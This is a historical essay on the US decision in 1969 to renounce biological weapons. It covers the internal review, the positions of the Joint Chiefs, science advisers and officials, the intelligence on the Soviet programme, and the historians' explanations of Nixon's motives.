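# The 1969 US unilateral renunciation of biological weapons

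## The American biological weapons programme and how it came under review

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Since the Second World War, the country had researched, produced and stockpiled these weapons, and developed systems to deliver them, for use in attack or retaliation. Nixon ended the offensive programme without asking the Soviet Union or anyone else to do the same. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), call it the first time a major power had unilaterally given up an entire category of weapon. The decision helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1972 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme.

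In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) gave as his main reason that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." He renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, limited future work to defence against disease, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He also backed a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which until then only Canada had supported. His commitments on chemical weapons were much more limited. The United States would keep its chemical arsenal but would not be the first to use it, and he would ask the Senate to ratify an old treaty to that effect.

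Nixon knew that other countries might not follow. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he denied that the new policy would leave the country open to surprise by an enemy "who does not observe these rational restraints," and promised that the intelligence agencies would keep monitoring foreign programmes.

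### Biological, chemical and toxin weapons

A biological weapon consists of a living organism, such as a bacterium, virus or fungus, prepared to cause disease in people, animals or crops, and the means of delivering it. A chemical weapon uses a non-living poison, such as mustard gas or a nerve agent. Officials in the 1960s routinely grouped the two as "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, though they have little in common as weapons.

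The clearest official account of how chemical and biological agents differ is in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report for Nixon's review, written by a committee of officials called the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group. Most chemical agents act quickly, which suits a battlefield, but an attacker must deliver them in large quantities. Biological agents cause illness only after an incubation period, so they are of little use to a commander who wants results that day. A small quantity could in principle infect people across hundreds of square miles, but the attacker would struggle to confine the effects to the target, and some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected.

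Toxins are hard to classify as either chemical or biological weapons. A toxin, such as the one that causes botulism, is a non-living poison made by a living organism. When the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explained this to a Senate committee in April 1969, its chairman, Senator J. William Fulbright, asked whether a toxin differed from a nerve gas only in its origin, and Meselson said yes. The army's definition of biological warfare at the time included "toxic biological products" as well as living organisms. Nixon's November announcement did not mention toxins, and he needed a second decision, in February 1970, to cover them.

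Officials also separated lethal agents from incapacitating ones, which were meant to make people ill temporarily rather than kill them but could still cause deaths. In an October 1969 summary, staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, estimated the lethality of chemical incapacitants at under 2 per cent, which could mean almost 2,000 deaths among 100,000 people.

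The only treaty on chemical and biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using them in war but not owning them, so a government could join and keep building a stockpile. The United States had signed the Protocol, but the Senate had never consented to ratification. By 1969 this was an embarrassment, because more than sixty countries had ratified. Meselson told the senators that these included every other member of NATO, the whole Warsaw Pact, Communist China and all the industrial powers except the United States and Japan.

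Governments had kept to the Protocol better than its critics might have expected. Meselson counted two verified cases of poison gas warfare since 1925, Italy's in Ethiopia in the 1930s and a more recent one in Yemen. The Political-Military Group added Japan's use of gas in China. Japanese forces had also spread disease in China during the Second World War, but the group mistakenly wrote that no country was known to have used biological weapons in modern times.

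### What the United States had in 1969

The programme had three main sites. Scientists did the research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army ran open-air trials at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced and stored the agents. The stocks consisted of lethal and incapacitating agents for use against people, and plant diseases for use against crops. The lethal stock included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax. The 1969 report lists two incapacitating biological agents in stock, while Tucker and Mahan list three.

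Living agents decay, so the army had to keep replacing them. The National Security Council staff gave the example of wheat rust, a fungal disease, of which the army replaced 16 tons a year for $800,000. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group put the yearly cost of replenishing all the biological stockpiles at $1.5 million. If the two figures are comparable, wheat rust accounted for about half of that. The Defense Department stopped the replacements in August 1969, pending the outcome of the review.

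After more than twenty-five years, the programme had little ready for war. According to the group, the forces kept no large inventory of dried agents for use against people. They had eight aircraft dispensers and no missile for biological agents, although the army had approved a design for one warhead. They also kept small amounts of agent in devices for what the group called special warfare. Defence was weaker still, as the United States had no system in service or in prospect that could detect a biological attack.

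The biological programme was also cheap. The group put its total cost at $36.4 million a year, including $29.4 million for research, development and testing. Research spending had peaked at $39 million in the 1964 financial year and had gradually fallen since. Accounts of the biological programme often give much larger sums, but these include chemical weapons. The group gave a proposed chemical budget of $172 million, so biological work made up less than a fifth of the combined total. The chemical budget included no money for buying lethal agents. Its largest item was $57 million for tear gas and similar riot control agents and the weapons to deliver them, most of which was a cost of the war in Vietnam.

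The programme conducted some of its tests among people who did not know about them. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin's summary of trials in which the army used substitutes that it believed were harmless. Testers dropped light bulbs filled with such a substitute in the New York subway and sprayed it from briefcases in Washington National Airport. There were similar trials in California, in Texas and over the Florida Keys. Guillemin also describes an experiment in which a real disease agent blew over vaccinated soldiers, all Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, who sat strapped to chairs in the Utah sun among cages of animals. The public learned about the city trials only in the 1970s, so they did not add to the pressure on Nixon in 1969.

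### When the weapons might be used

The Political-Military Group looked for a document that set out American policy on these weapons and reported that, as of 1969, none existed. It found only a series of partial statements that did not agree.

The only public statement by a president came in 1943, when Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use poison gas first and threatened to retaliate with gas against anyone who did. In 1959 President Eisenhower's government adopted a secret policy paper that was far more permissive. Under it, the country would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons whenever they made its forces more effective, with the decision left to the president. The Kennedy administration rescinded the paper in January 1963, and no president replaced it.

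The closest thing to a doctrine was a letter that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent to the Secretary of State in November 1966. McNamara saw the weapons as a deterrent, since an enemy might hold back from using them if the United States had a credible ability to do so. The president did not then expect to authorise lethal agents against people unless another country had used them first. But McNamara wrote that the president might authorise incapacitating agents "in certain situations of national urgency," and did not make this conditional on an enemy using such weapons first.

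The United States had a reasonably firm policy against using lethal biological weapons first, but no settled policy on other biological weapons. The National Security Council staff called the position on incapacitating and anti-crop agents "uncertain and undefined," and noted that the government had kept open the option of using them first if the president approved. The rule requiring that approval was only Defense Department policy, and the Political-Military Group could find no presidential directive that required it.

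### Pressure from outside, 1966 to 1969

Scientists began seeking a review nearly three years before Nixon ordered one. In September 1966 a group of 22 started collecting signatures on a letter to President Lyndon Johnson, and on 14 February 1967 they delivered it to the White House with more than 5,000 names. According to their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), the signers included 17 Nobel laureates and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences. They wanted a clear commitment not to use gas or germs first, and a high-level study of how to strengthen worldwide restraints on both. *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President to …*, Kramer's report in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, led with their request that Johnson stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam. Four of the scientists, including Meselson, spent an hour and a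 half with Johnson's science adviser and a senior arms control official. Johnson left office without ordering a full review.

In March 1968, thousands of sheep grazing outside the Dugway proving ground died after an aircraft tested a nerve gas spray system there. Meselson put the number at about 6,000 and thought the cause was the nerve agent VX or something closely related to it. Other accounts put the toll as low as about 3,000. A secret weapons programme had killed livestock on a large scale in an American state, and the dead animals could be photographed.

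On 4 February 1969 NBC broadcast a report on chemical and biological warfare in its television magazine programme *First Tuesday*. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, watched it and began questioning the army. He became its most persistent critic on the subject in Congress.

McCarthy attended on 30 April when the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations met behind closed doors with Meselson as its only witness. The committee's printed record, *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), shows how little Congress knew. Fulbright admitted at the outset that he knew almost nothing about the subject, and later had to ask whether the United States had signed the Geneva Protocol. Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, asked where Fort Detrick was. Meselson could describe each of the seven standard chemical agents from an unclassified army manual. For biological agents,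 the manual gave only three invented diseases, with names such as "Toledo infection," because the real ones were secret. Meselson complained that secrecy had largely shielded the programmes from scrutiny by the public and above all by Congress, and that policy had suffered as a result. The committee published the hearing in June, with deletions.

In May the debate turned to an army plan to send about 27,000 tons of surplus chemical munitions across the country by rail, load them onto ships and sink them in the Atlantic. The army had dumped chemical weapons at sea before, in Operation CHASE, short for "cut holes and sink 'em." This time McCarthy and others made the plan public, people along the route objected, and the army had to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice.

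On 8 July nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island then under US administration, and 23 soldiers and a civilian needed medical attention. Ten days later the press reported the leak and revealed that the United States kept such weapons on the island. Washington promised to remove them. Nixon's review had been ordered six weeks before the leak, which is nevertheless often listed among its causes. The leak did make it harder for the government to drop the matter.

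The Vietnam War was the background to all of these events. American forces had used CS, a powerful tear gas, there since 1965, and by late 1969 they had used 1,600 tons of it in eighteen months. The government had first defended the gas as a humane way to deal with crowds or with fighters mixed in among civilians. The National Security Council staff conceded privately that forces were now using it well beyond that, including in combination with high explosives and other lethal weapons. The army was also spraying herbicides, mostly to clear cover along roads and rivers and around camps, and sometimes to destroy crops. The US government maintained that the Geneva Protocol covered neither tear gas nor herbicides, but many other governments disagreed about the gas.

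Very little of this concerned biological weapons. A nerve agent killed the sheep, another leaked on Okinawa, and the munitions bound for the Atlantic and the gas and defoliants used in Vietnam were also chemical. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's list of reasons for public hostility included only one biological item, the Communist accusation, by then more than fifteen years old, that the United States had waged germ warfare in Korea. Pressure specifically about biological weapons came mostly from diplomats. In August 1968 Britain had circulated a paper at the Geneva disarmament talks that treated them as a separate subject, and Fulbright cited it as one reason for holding his hearing.

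Critics and officials alike used the label "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, as if it described one programme, so a scandal about nerve gas counted against Fort Detrick too. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the government's papers from these years, includes minutes of a staff meeting at which the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, urged the department to drop the term because it lumped two separate programmes together. Public anger explains why a review took place in 1969, but it does not explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons, which had caused almost none of that anger, and kept chemical weapons.

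### Laird's memorandum and the order for a review

On 30 April, the day of the Senate hearing, Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the organisation of the chemical and biological programmes, national policy on them and the government's "public posture." He wanted the National Security Council to take up the matter at once. Wampler reads the memorandum as an attempt to pre-empt criticism that Laird expected to grow. Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared the concern, and on 23 May he advised Nixon to order a study, citing uncertainty about existing policy and rising public attention.

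On 28 May, Kissinger issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59), which asked the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to review the whole subject together. They were to assess the threat from other countries, the circumstances in which the United States might use such weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and the country's testing, stockpiling and research. They were also to say where the line between lethal and non-lethal agents lay and whether the country should ratify the Geneva Protocol. Nixon later described this as the first thorough review of the subject ever undertaken at presidential level, though in his written statement he claimed only that there had been none in over fifteen years.

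Kissinger wanted the report by 5 September, but the Defense Department was late with its part and he moved the deadline to 5 October. Meanwhile, Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the American delegation there would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position. In early November, House and Senate negotiators cut $10.5 million, about 11 per cent, from the president's request for research on chemical and biological agents and their delivery systems. The finished report is dated 10 November, and the National Security Council met to discuss it on 18 November.

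The main dates from there to the treaty's entry into force are these:

- **30 April 1969:** Laird asks for a review; Meselson testifies to the Senate committee.
- **28 May 1969:** Kissinger issues NSSM 59.
- **10 July 1969:** Britain presents its draft treaty against biological warfare in Geneva.
- **18 November 1969:** The National Security Council discusses the report.
- **25 November 1969:** Nixon announces the renunciation. A classified order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, or NSDM 35, puts it into effect.
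- **14 February 1970:** Nixon extends the renunciation to toxins.
- **1971 to 1973:** The army destroys its biological stocks.
- **10 April 1972:** The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign.
- **22 January 1975:** President Gerald Ford ratifies both the Convention and the Geneva Protocol, fifty years after the United States signed the latter.
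- **26 March 1975:** The Convention enters into force.

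## Whether to keep the weapons: the argument inside the government in 1969

By the autumn of 1969 Nixon's review had produced four options for biological weapons. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, or keep only the incapacitating ones. It could give up all its weapons but continue both offensive and defensive research. Or it could restrict itself to defensive research, studying attack only as far as it needed to avoid surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep everything, but all the other agencies favoured defensive research alone.

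The two sides met twice. On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of the senior officials who checked policy papers before they went to the president. The minutes of that meeting are the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). On 18 November the full National Security Council discussed the question with Nixon present. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the second meeting, Kissinger's briefing paper and the main intelligence estimate. Both sets of minutes are condensed, so they record people's positions more reliably than their reasons.

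### The Joint Chiefs' case

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Nixon that the biological programme's main value was deterrence. An enemy would hesitate to spread disease among Americans if Americans could do the same in return, and if deterrence failed the country would have at least a modest means of retaliation. Without the weapons, a president could answer a biological attack only with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and Wheeler warned that a nuclear response might escalate the conflict. He added that no other non-communist country had such a programme.

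The Chiefs based their idea of deterrence on the history of gas. Wheeler said that no country had begun using chemical weapons against an enemy that also had them. The Italians had used gas in Africa and the Egyptians in Yemen, both against people who could not retaliate in kind. Laird had made the same point in public in August. Neither mentioned Japan's biological attacks on China, which also fit the pattern because China had no biological weapons.

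Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Chiefs in October, was more concerned about the future. If the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on strict limits to their nuclear forces, he said, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability without a comparable one of its own. Such limits would leave Washington less able to count on nuclear weapons to deter every other kind of attack. The two governments opened their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki on 17 November, the day before the council met.

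Wheeler also stressed how little the weapons cost. He put agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year and said four-fifths of the programme was research, development and testing. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report listed $1.5 million for replacing decayed stocks and $5.5 million for running the production plant, which add up to his $7 million. Research would continue in some form under every option, so giving up the weapons would save very little.

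Rebuilding the weapons would take years. Wheeler said the plant at Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official who opposed the Chiefs, gave the same estimate for starting from nothing. His colleague Richard Pedersen wondered whether drug companies could do the work faster in wartime. Vannoy first said commercial plants would be unsuitable, then conceded that they might help, but he thought the means of delivery would be as hard to develop as the agents. The Chiefs worried that they would have much less than two years' warning of a war.

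Vannoy told the October meeting that without inspections on the ground the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another state could produce biological weapons, and Edward Proctor of the CIA agreed. The Chiefs therefore only had to point out that nobody could rule out a large Soviet biological arsenal, and that by the time anyone discovered one the United States might be unable to catch up.

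Their last argument was that incapacitating agents would be useful in an attack. Vannoy told the October meeting that American forces planning to capture an island could first spread an agent that, within two to four days, would give people there a high fever lasting a week or ten days. The Political-Military Group listed similar uses, such as disrupting an enemy's rear areas or overcoming isolated pockets of troops, and noted that in some circumstances this might be more humane than using conventional weapons. Chemical agents were not yet a substitute. The army had 49 tons of a chemical incapacitant, but Vannoy admitted that it was not very good, and the group thought commanders were unlikely to use it because its effects came on slowly and varied too much.

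The argument for keeping the weapons was that they were insurance against a danger the country could not measure. Keeping the capability cost $7 million a year. The country could expand it in a month, but would need at least two years to rebuild it once abandoned.

### The case for giving them up

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House, made its own study during the review, and Meselson contributed to it. The committee recommended ending the offensive programme on practical grounds. Biological weapons took days to work, and nobody could predict how far a disease would spread or how many people it would affect. An agent might also survive in animals or in the ground after the war and infect the local population and any occupying troops.

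Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, was the committee's chief link to the review. At the November meeting he said that the value of being able to retaliate with biological weapons was unclear, because the effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear and those of the retaliation another two weeks. He added that nobody knew how the agents would spread or whether they would start epidemics.

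The National Security Council staff had worked through the same problem in October. If an enemy released an agent over an American city, the first sign would be people falling ill, because the country had no device to detect the agent. Doctors would have to realise that the outbreak was not natural. The government would then have to establish who was responsible, deliver its own agents and wait for them to take effect. The enemy, having planned the attack, could use that time to protect its own people. The staff concluded that retaliation in kind could be neither timely nor effective and would probably achieve no military objective.

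A secret attack would make the difficulty worse, since the United States might never learn whom to retaliate against. The staff thought that such an attack could kill large numbers of Americans, but that the only useful precautions were public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Laird had conceded in his August statement that the deterrent value of biological work was less clear than that of chemical weapons, because the source of an attack might remain unknown.

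The president could answer a large attack from a known attacker with nuclear weapons. Civilian analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which tested the services' plans against their cost and purpose, also concluded that biological weapons added little to what the country already had. Spiers had said that he could imagine using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, though the country would then also be using nuclear ones. In October, Kissinger asked why it would need biological weapons at all in that case. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there could spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

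The critics doubted that killing or sickening civilians weeks after an attack would help to win a war, but nobody in these discussions claimed that the weapons would fail to kill. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, said that American experiments had shown they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. In the final report, the Political-Military Group listed uncertain control as an argument against the weapons, but added in a footnote that tests suggested commanders could control them in anything short of a strategic attack.

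They were equally sceptical about incapacitating agents. The council's staff saw no use for them in retaliation, and thought they might give the United States a military advantage only if it struck first against an unprepared, undefended enemy that could not escalate, by which the staff meant forces in what they called the third world. Most governments, including most American allies, would regard such an attack as illegal, and the victims might not be able to tell an incapacitating agent from a lethal one. Vannoy acknowledged that some children, old people and people already ill would die. Kissinger told Nixon in November that the country's incapacitating agents were "lethal to anyone without two nurses." Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, doubted even the example of the island, because there was little evidence of how badly the agent would disable its defenders.

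The critics also had an answer on cost, which was that the programme was cheap because it was small. Wheeler himself said the stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and Vannoy said there was no militarily significant quantity of lethal agent. The council's staff noted that the programme would have to grow if the country wanted a full capability. The Chiefs could not easily claim both that the weapons cost almost nothing and that they would deter the Soviet Union. They might have replied that the Soviets did not know how small the stocks were. The Pentagon's civilian leaders used that argument to defend a modest chemical arsenal, but nobody used it for biological weapons at either meeting.

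The Political-Military Group also set out the drawbacks of renunciation. If research were limited to defence, the country would learn less, lose some experienced staff and face a greater danger that an enemy would surprise it with something new. Before the October meeting, Kissinger's staff suggested one way to reduce that risk. Their notes for him, the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, called the idea of a biological deterrent "doubtful at best," but pointed out that the country could resume production quickly if it kept the existing plant ready. At that stage some officials imagined giving up the weapons while keeping the means to make them.

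### The proliferation argument

Another argument for renunciation concerned countries other than the Soviet Union. Governments that could never afford nuclear weapons could acquire biological ones. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, a state with even a limited modern industry could develop a crude capability. Much of the knowledge was public, existing pharmaceutical plants could be adapted, and delivery could be simple. When Kissinger asked in October whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone present agreed that they could.

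Meselson and other scientists concluded that the United States had more to lose from the spread of biological weapons than to gain from owning them. It already had the strongest nuclear and conventional forces in the world, so biological weapons added little to its power. But they might give a weak country a "poor man's atomic bomb", able to threaten American cities at little cost. It made no sense for the richest country to do the hard work of perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that others could then copy.

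American work could encourage the spread of biological weapons by helping foreign scientists directly. The intelligence agencies reported in February 1969 that the Soviet Union knew the properties of various biological agents partly from "open US literature." The work could also persuade foreign governments that the weapons were valuable, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads was still paying to develop them. If the United States gave up biological weapons after examining them thoroughly, other governments might decide that they were not worth having.

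One objection to the second claim is that one of Washington's main reasons for giving up biological weapons was that it had nuclear ones. A government without nuclear weapons could accept the whole American analysis and still want a biological arsenal, because it had nothing better. Supporters of renunciation could answer that the other defects of biological weapons, namely their delayed effect, unpredictable spread and danger to the user's own side, would trouble any government. They could add that renunciation would strengthen the general feeling that decent states did not own such weapons.

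The proliferation argument is prominent in later explanations of the decision but appears little in the government's own papers. The Political-Military Group gave three reasons against keeping lethal biological weapons: they were hard to control, the country did not need them for deterrence, and they limited its freedom in arms control. It did not list proliferation among them, although it noted in its summary of events abroad that a United Nations expert panel had warned of the danger that July. Kissinger did not mention proliferation when he summarised the arguments for Nixon, and according to the minutes nobody raised it on 18 November. The argument may have influenced people through the science advisers or in private conversation, but the officials who recommended renunciation could reach their conclusion without it.

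### What American intelligence knew about the Soviet programme

The most recent formal assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies, dated 13 February 1969. The agencies wrote that in earlier years they could explain virtually all the evidence from the Soviet Union as work on public health or on defence against biological attack. More recent evidence pointed to the development of weapons. Soviet military scientists were testing combinations of vaccines that had little relevance to ordinary health needs, and the agencies could find no satisfactory peaceful explanation for experiments on spreading a toxin through the air. They believed that the Soviet Union could produce and stockpile militarily significant quantities of biological agents, but they did not have enough evidence to estimate which agents it might have, or how much.

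The estimate was more reassuring about Soviet intentions. The analysts thought it highly unlikely that Moscow would use biological weapons in a first strategic strike, though it might use them later in a general war. They found signs of strict political control, and they expected Soviet leaders to hesitate because their own population was vulnerable. Some evidence suggested that commanders might receive permission to use the weapons if their forces were retreating.

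By the autumn officials were, if anything, less confident. In October Proctor told the Review Group that the CIA had no information about Soviet plans and that the information it did have was ambiguous at best. The agency knew of Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but of none with biological ones. Loomis pointed out that this proved little, since biological weapons were best used in a secret attack, which an army would not need to rehearse in the field. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him that a major effort was under way, but he did not know whether it was chemical or biological. After the meeting the staff noted that the agencies were re-examining some of the evidence behind the February estimate.

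Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, briefed Nixon on 18 November. In his prepared text, he began by admitting that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions in both fields was "very limited." Nixon remarked that he hoped the government knew more about its own weapons than about Soviet ones.

The evidence on Soviet chemical weapons was much better than the evidence on biological ones. The February estimate put the Soviet chemical stockpile at about 275,000 tons, compared with about 30,000 for the United States, but warned that the Soviet figure might be too high. Analysts knew the main Soviet agents and a good deal about how Soviet commanders planned to use them. Officials could therefore point to a known Soviet force when they argued for keeping chemical weapons. They had suspicions about a Soviet biological programme but did not learn its real size until much later.

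The Chiefs saw this ignorance as a reason to keep the weapons. The National Security Council staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable" but concluded the opposite because biological weapons would not protect the country from it even if it was real.

### The meeting of 18 November

Most of the government had decided before the council met. In his briefing paper, Kissinger recommended that Nixon choose defensive research, with only enough offensive work to guard against technological surprise. Laird telephoned Kissinger on the evening of 17 November and told him that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. When they spoke again shortly before noon the next day, Laird said he did not consider biological weapons strategic, and Kissinger agreed that the country should keep research for defence.

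State Department officials had written the president's decision for him. Their draft of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969), dated 17 November, stated that Nixon had considered the review and decided that the United States would stockpile no biological agents and would continue research only for defence and to avoid technological surprise. The officials wanted to announce the decision as early as possible so that American diplomats could use it in the disarmament debate then under way at the United Nations.

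The council met in the Cabinet Room at 3:44 p.m. for an hour and three-quarters. Nixon opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said it was one "about which we have little real knowledge." After Helms spoke, Wheeler defended chemical weapons at length, then argued that the country must keep its biological stockpile and the option of producing more.

Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then said he would welcome a limit to research and development. DuBridge questioned the value of retaliation. Nixon asked whether the British draft treaty would allow research for defence, and Secretary of State William Rogers thought its language was flexible enough. Wheeler then conceded that the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would like to see a minimal research programme "pointed to defense."

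In one meeting Wheeler had moved from keeping a full capability to accepting the position that every other agency already held. The minutes give no reason for the change, and nobody had produced a new fact. McRae had raised the same objections as DuBridge with Vannoy in October, and Wheeler had presumably heard them before he arrived. His own words suggest that he saw which way the discussion was going and preferred to save his influence for chemical weapons. If so, he succeeded, as the United States kept its chemical arsenal and its stocks in Germany, which the Chiefs wanted.

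Laird later recalled that the Chiefs had not objected to ending the biological programme. The minutes support him only in part. The Chiefs objected through Vannoy in October, and Wheeler repeated the objection directly to Nixon. But by the end of the meeting no one was still defending the weapons, and Rogers could say that there was "not really much disagreement."

Laird himself went further than anyone else. He told Nixon that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce biological warfare while continuing research and immunisation. The State Department's draft had been more cautious. It ended the stockpile but only reaffirmed a policy of not using biological weapons first, which left open their use in retaliation. NSDM 35, the order Nixon approved a week later, ruled out any use, even in retaliation.

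Much of the remaining discussion was about how to present the decision. Nixon asked for a simple statement within 48 hours that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. He wanted it in the Monday newspapers, but he announced the decision on the following Tuesday, after he and his senior advisers had explained it to selected members of Congress over breakfast.

### Why the decision did not depend on Soviet reciprocity

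Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return because his advisers thought the weapons had little value. Governments usually treat their weapons as something to trade, since a country that disarms first loses bargaining power and may face an armed rival alone.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Suppose that holding biological weapons does the United States 3 units of harm, counting money, accidents, bad publicity and any encouragement to other countries. Suppose also that the weapons are worth nothing against a rival without them. Against a rival that has them, the critics would value them at 1 and the Chiefs, who thought that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe, would value them at 5.

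| Illustration with invented numbers | Rival is armed | Rival is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Critics' view:** keep the weapons | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| **Critics' view:** renounce them | 0 | 0 |
| **Chiefs' view:** keep the weapons | 5 − 3 = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| **Chiefs' view:** renounce them | 0 | 0 |

A zero in the table means that American weapons make no difference, not that the country is safe. An armed rival is dangerous whatever the United States does.

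On the critics' numbers, renouncing the weapons is better by 2 if the Soviet Union is armed and by 3 if it is not. The United States should therefore give them up without waiting to find out which is true, and a Soviet promise to disarm, though welcome, would not change the decision. On the Chiefs' numbers, the United States does better to keep its weapons if the Soviet Union keeps its own, and to give them up if the Soviet Union does, so it needs reciprocity, and inspections to confirm that the Soviet Union has disarmed.

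Intelligence also matters much more under the Chiefs' numbers. If *p* is the probability that the rival is armed, keeping the weapons is worth 5*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. Officials would have had to judge whether a Soviet arsenal was more likely than that, using evidence that Helms called very limited. Under the critics' numbers, keeping the weapons is worth *p* − 3, which is negative even if the rival is certain to be armed. That is why officials could be confident about ending the US programme while knowing so little about the Soviet one.

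The table does not fully capture Vannoy's point about nuclear arms control. He was in effect saying that the value might be 1 today and 5 in ten years, if treaties reduced the nuclear forces that made biological weapons redundant. Because rebuilding would take two or three years, a country that disarmed when the value was low might regret it if the value rose. Kissinger's staff had the idea of keeping the production plant ready, which would have addressed this problem but weakened the claim that the United States had given up the weapons for good.

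The same officials reasoned differently about chemical weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that eliminating the lethal chemical arsenal unilaterally would give up major bargaining leverage, an argument it did not make for biological weapons. Chemical weapons also worked quickly, and since a Soviet gas attack would force American troops into cumbersome protective clothing, responding in kind would at least slow the enemy down too. Most of Nixon's advisers thought these benefits justified keeping chemical weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them.

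### Explanations of Nixon's motives

Nixon publicly justified the decision by citing the weapons' unpredictable and uncontrollable effects. Historians have offered several other explanations, and the papers from 1969 support some better than others.

Military judgement is the best-supported explanation for the decision. Kissinger's briefing paper, the staff summary and Laird's remarks all rest on the claim that the weapons had no good use. Nixon seems to have shared that view. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. But the weapons were not a technical failure. In *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme, Jonathan Tucker wrote that the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended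 it. That seems inconsistent with the meagre stocks that the government's review found, unless Tucker meant that the scientists had shown what the weapons could do before the forces had bought many of them. If they had, the weapons' unpredictability was only part of the problem, and the more important part was that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary.

Other accounts credit scientists. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) traces the decision to a chance airport meeting between Kissinger and Meselson, former Harvard colleagues. It also describes the scientists' petition as opposing any future development of biological warfare, which goes further than the petition did. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, and it presents him as a president who listened. There is better evidence of the scientists' influence in Nixon's own statement, where he thanked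 the scientific community for its help through the Science Advisory Committee, and in the decisive meeting, where DuBridge spoke for renunciation. Meselson also privately circulated a paper in September, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969). As its title suggests, it was mainly about ratifying the Protocol, not ending production. The scientists gave the government reasons it could use, but Laird and the Pentagon's civilian analysts had reached the same conclusion inside the department that owned the weapons, and that probably counted for more with Wheeler.

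Robert McElroy, in *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), treats the decision as a case of moral norms shaping government policy. The minutes offer only a little support for this. In October Kissinger asked whether the country would refuse, on moral grounds, to use biological weapons first even if it could do so secretly. Spiers replied that he could see some circumstances for first use, and the discussion moved on. Moral feeling had more effect indirectly, because officials were constantly aware that the public and foreign governments found the weapons repellent. The staff summary called the political consequences of a full capability "unacceptable."

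Officials raised concerns about public opinion throughout the meeting of 18 November. Laird complained that the review lacked a plan for handling Congress and the press, and Nixon said that public relations were very important. The State Department's haste to use the decision at the United Nations shows that diplomacy mattered too, but the pressure from abroad was not overwhelming. Ambassador Yost told Nixon that there would be no immediate problem if the United States took a generally cooperative position, and in October Spiers had said that the British draft treaty was not a high priority.

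The case for Vietnam as a motive is more indirect. Nixon was under attack over the war and over the use of tear gas and herbicides in it. Renouncing biological weapons might have softened the criticism while the army went on using both. His advisers meant to protect tear gas. Attorney General John Mitchell said that the police needed it, and Nixon said that the country needed it and would use it. The minutes of the meeting don't record anyone proposing to give up biological weapons to distract attention from the war.

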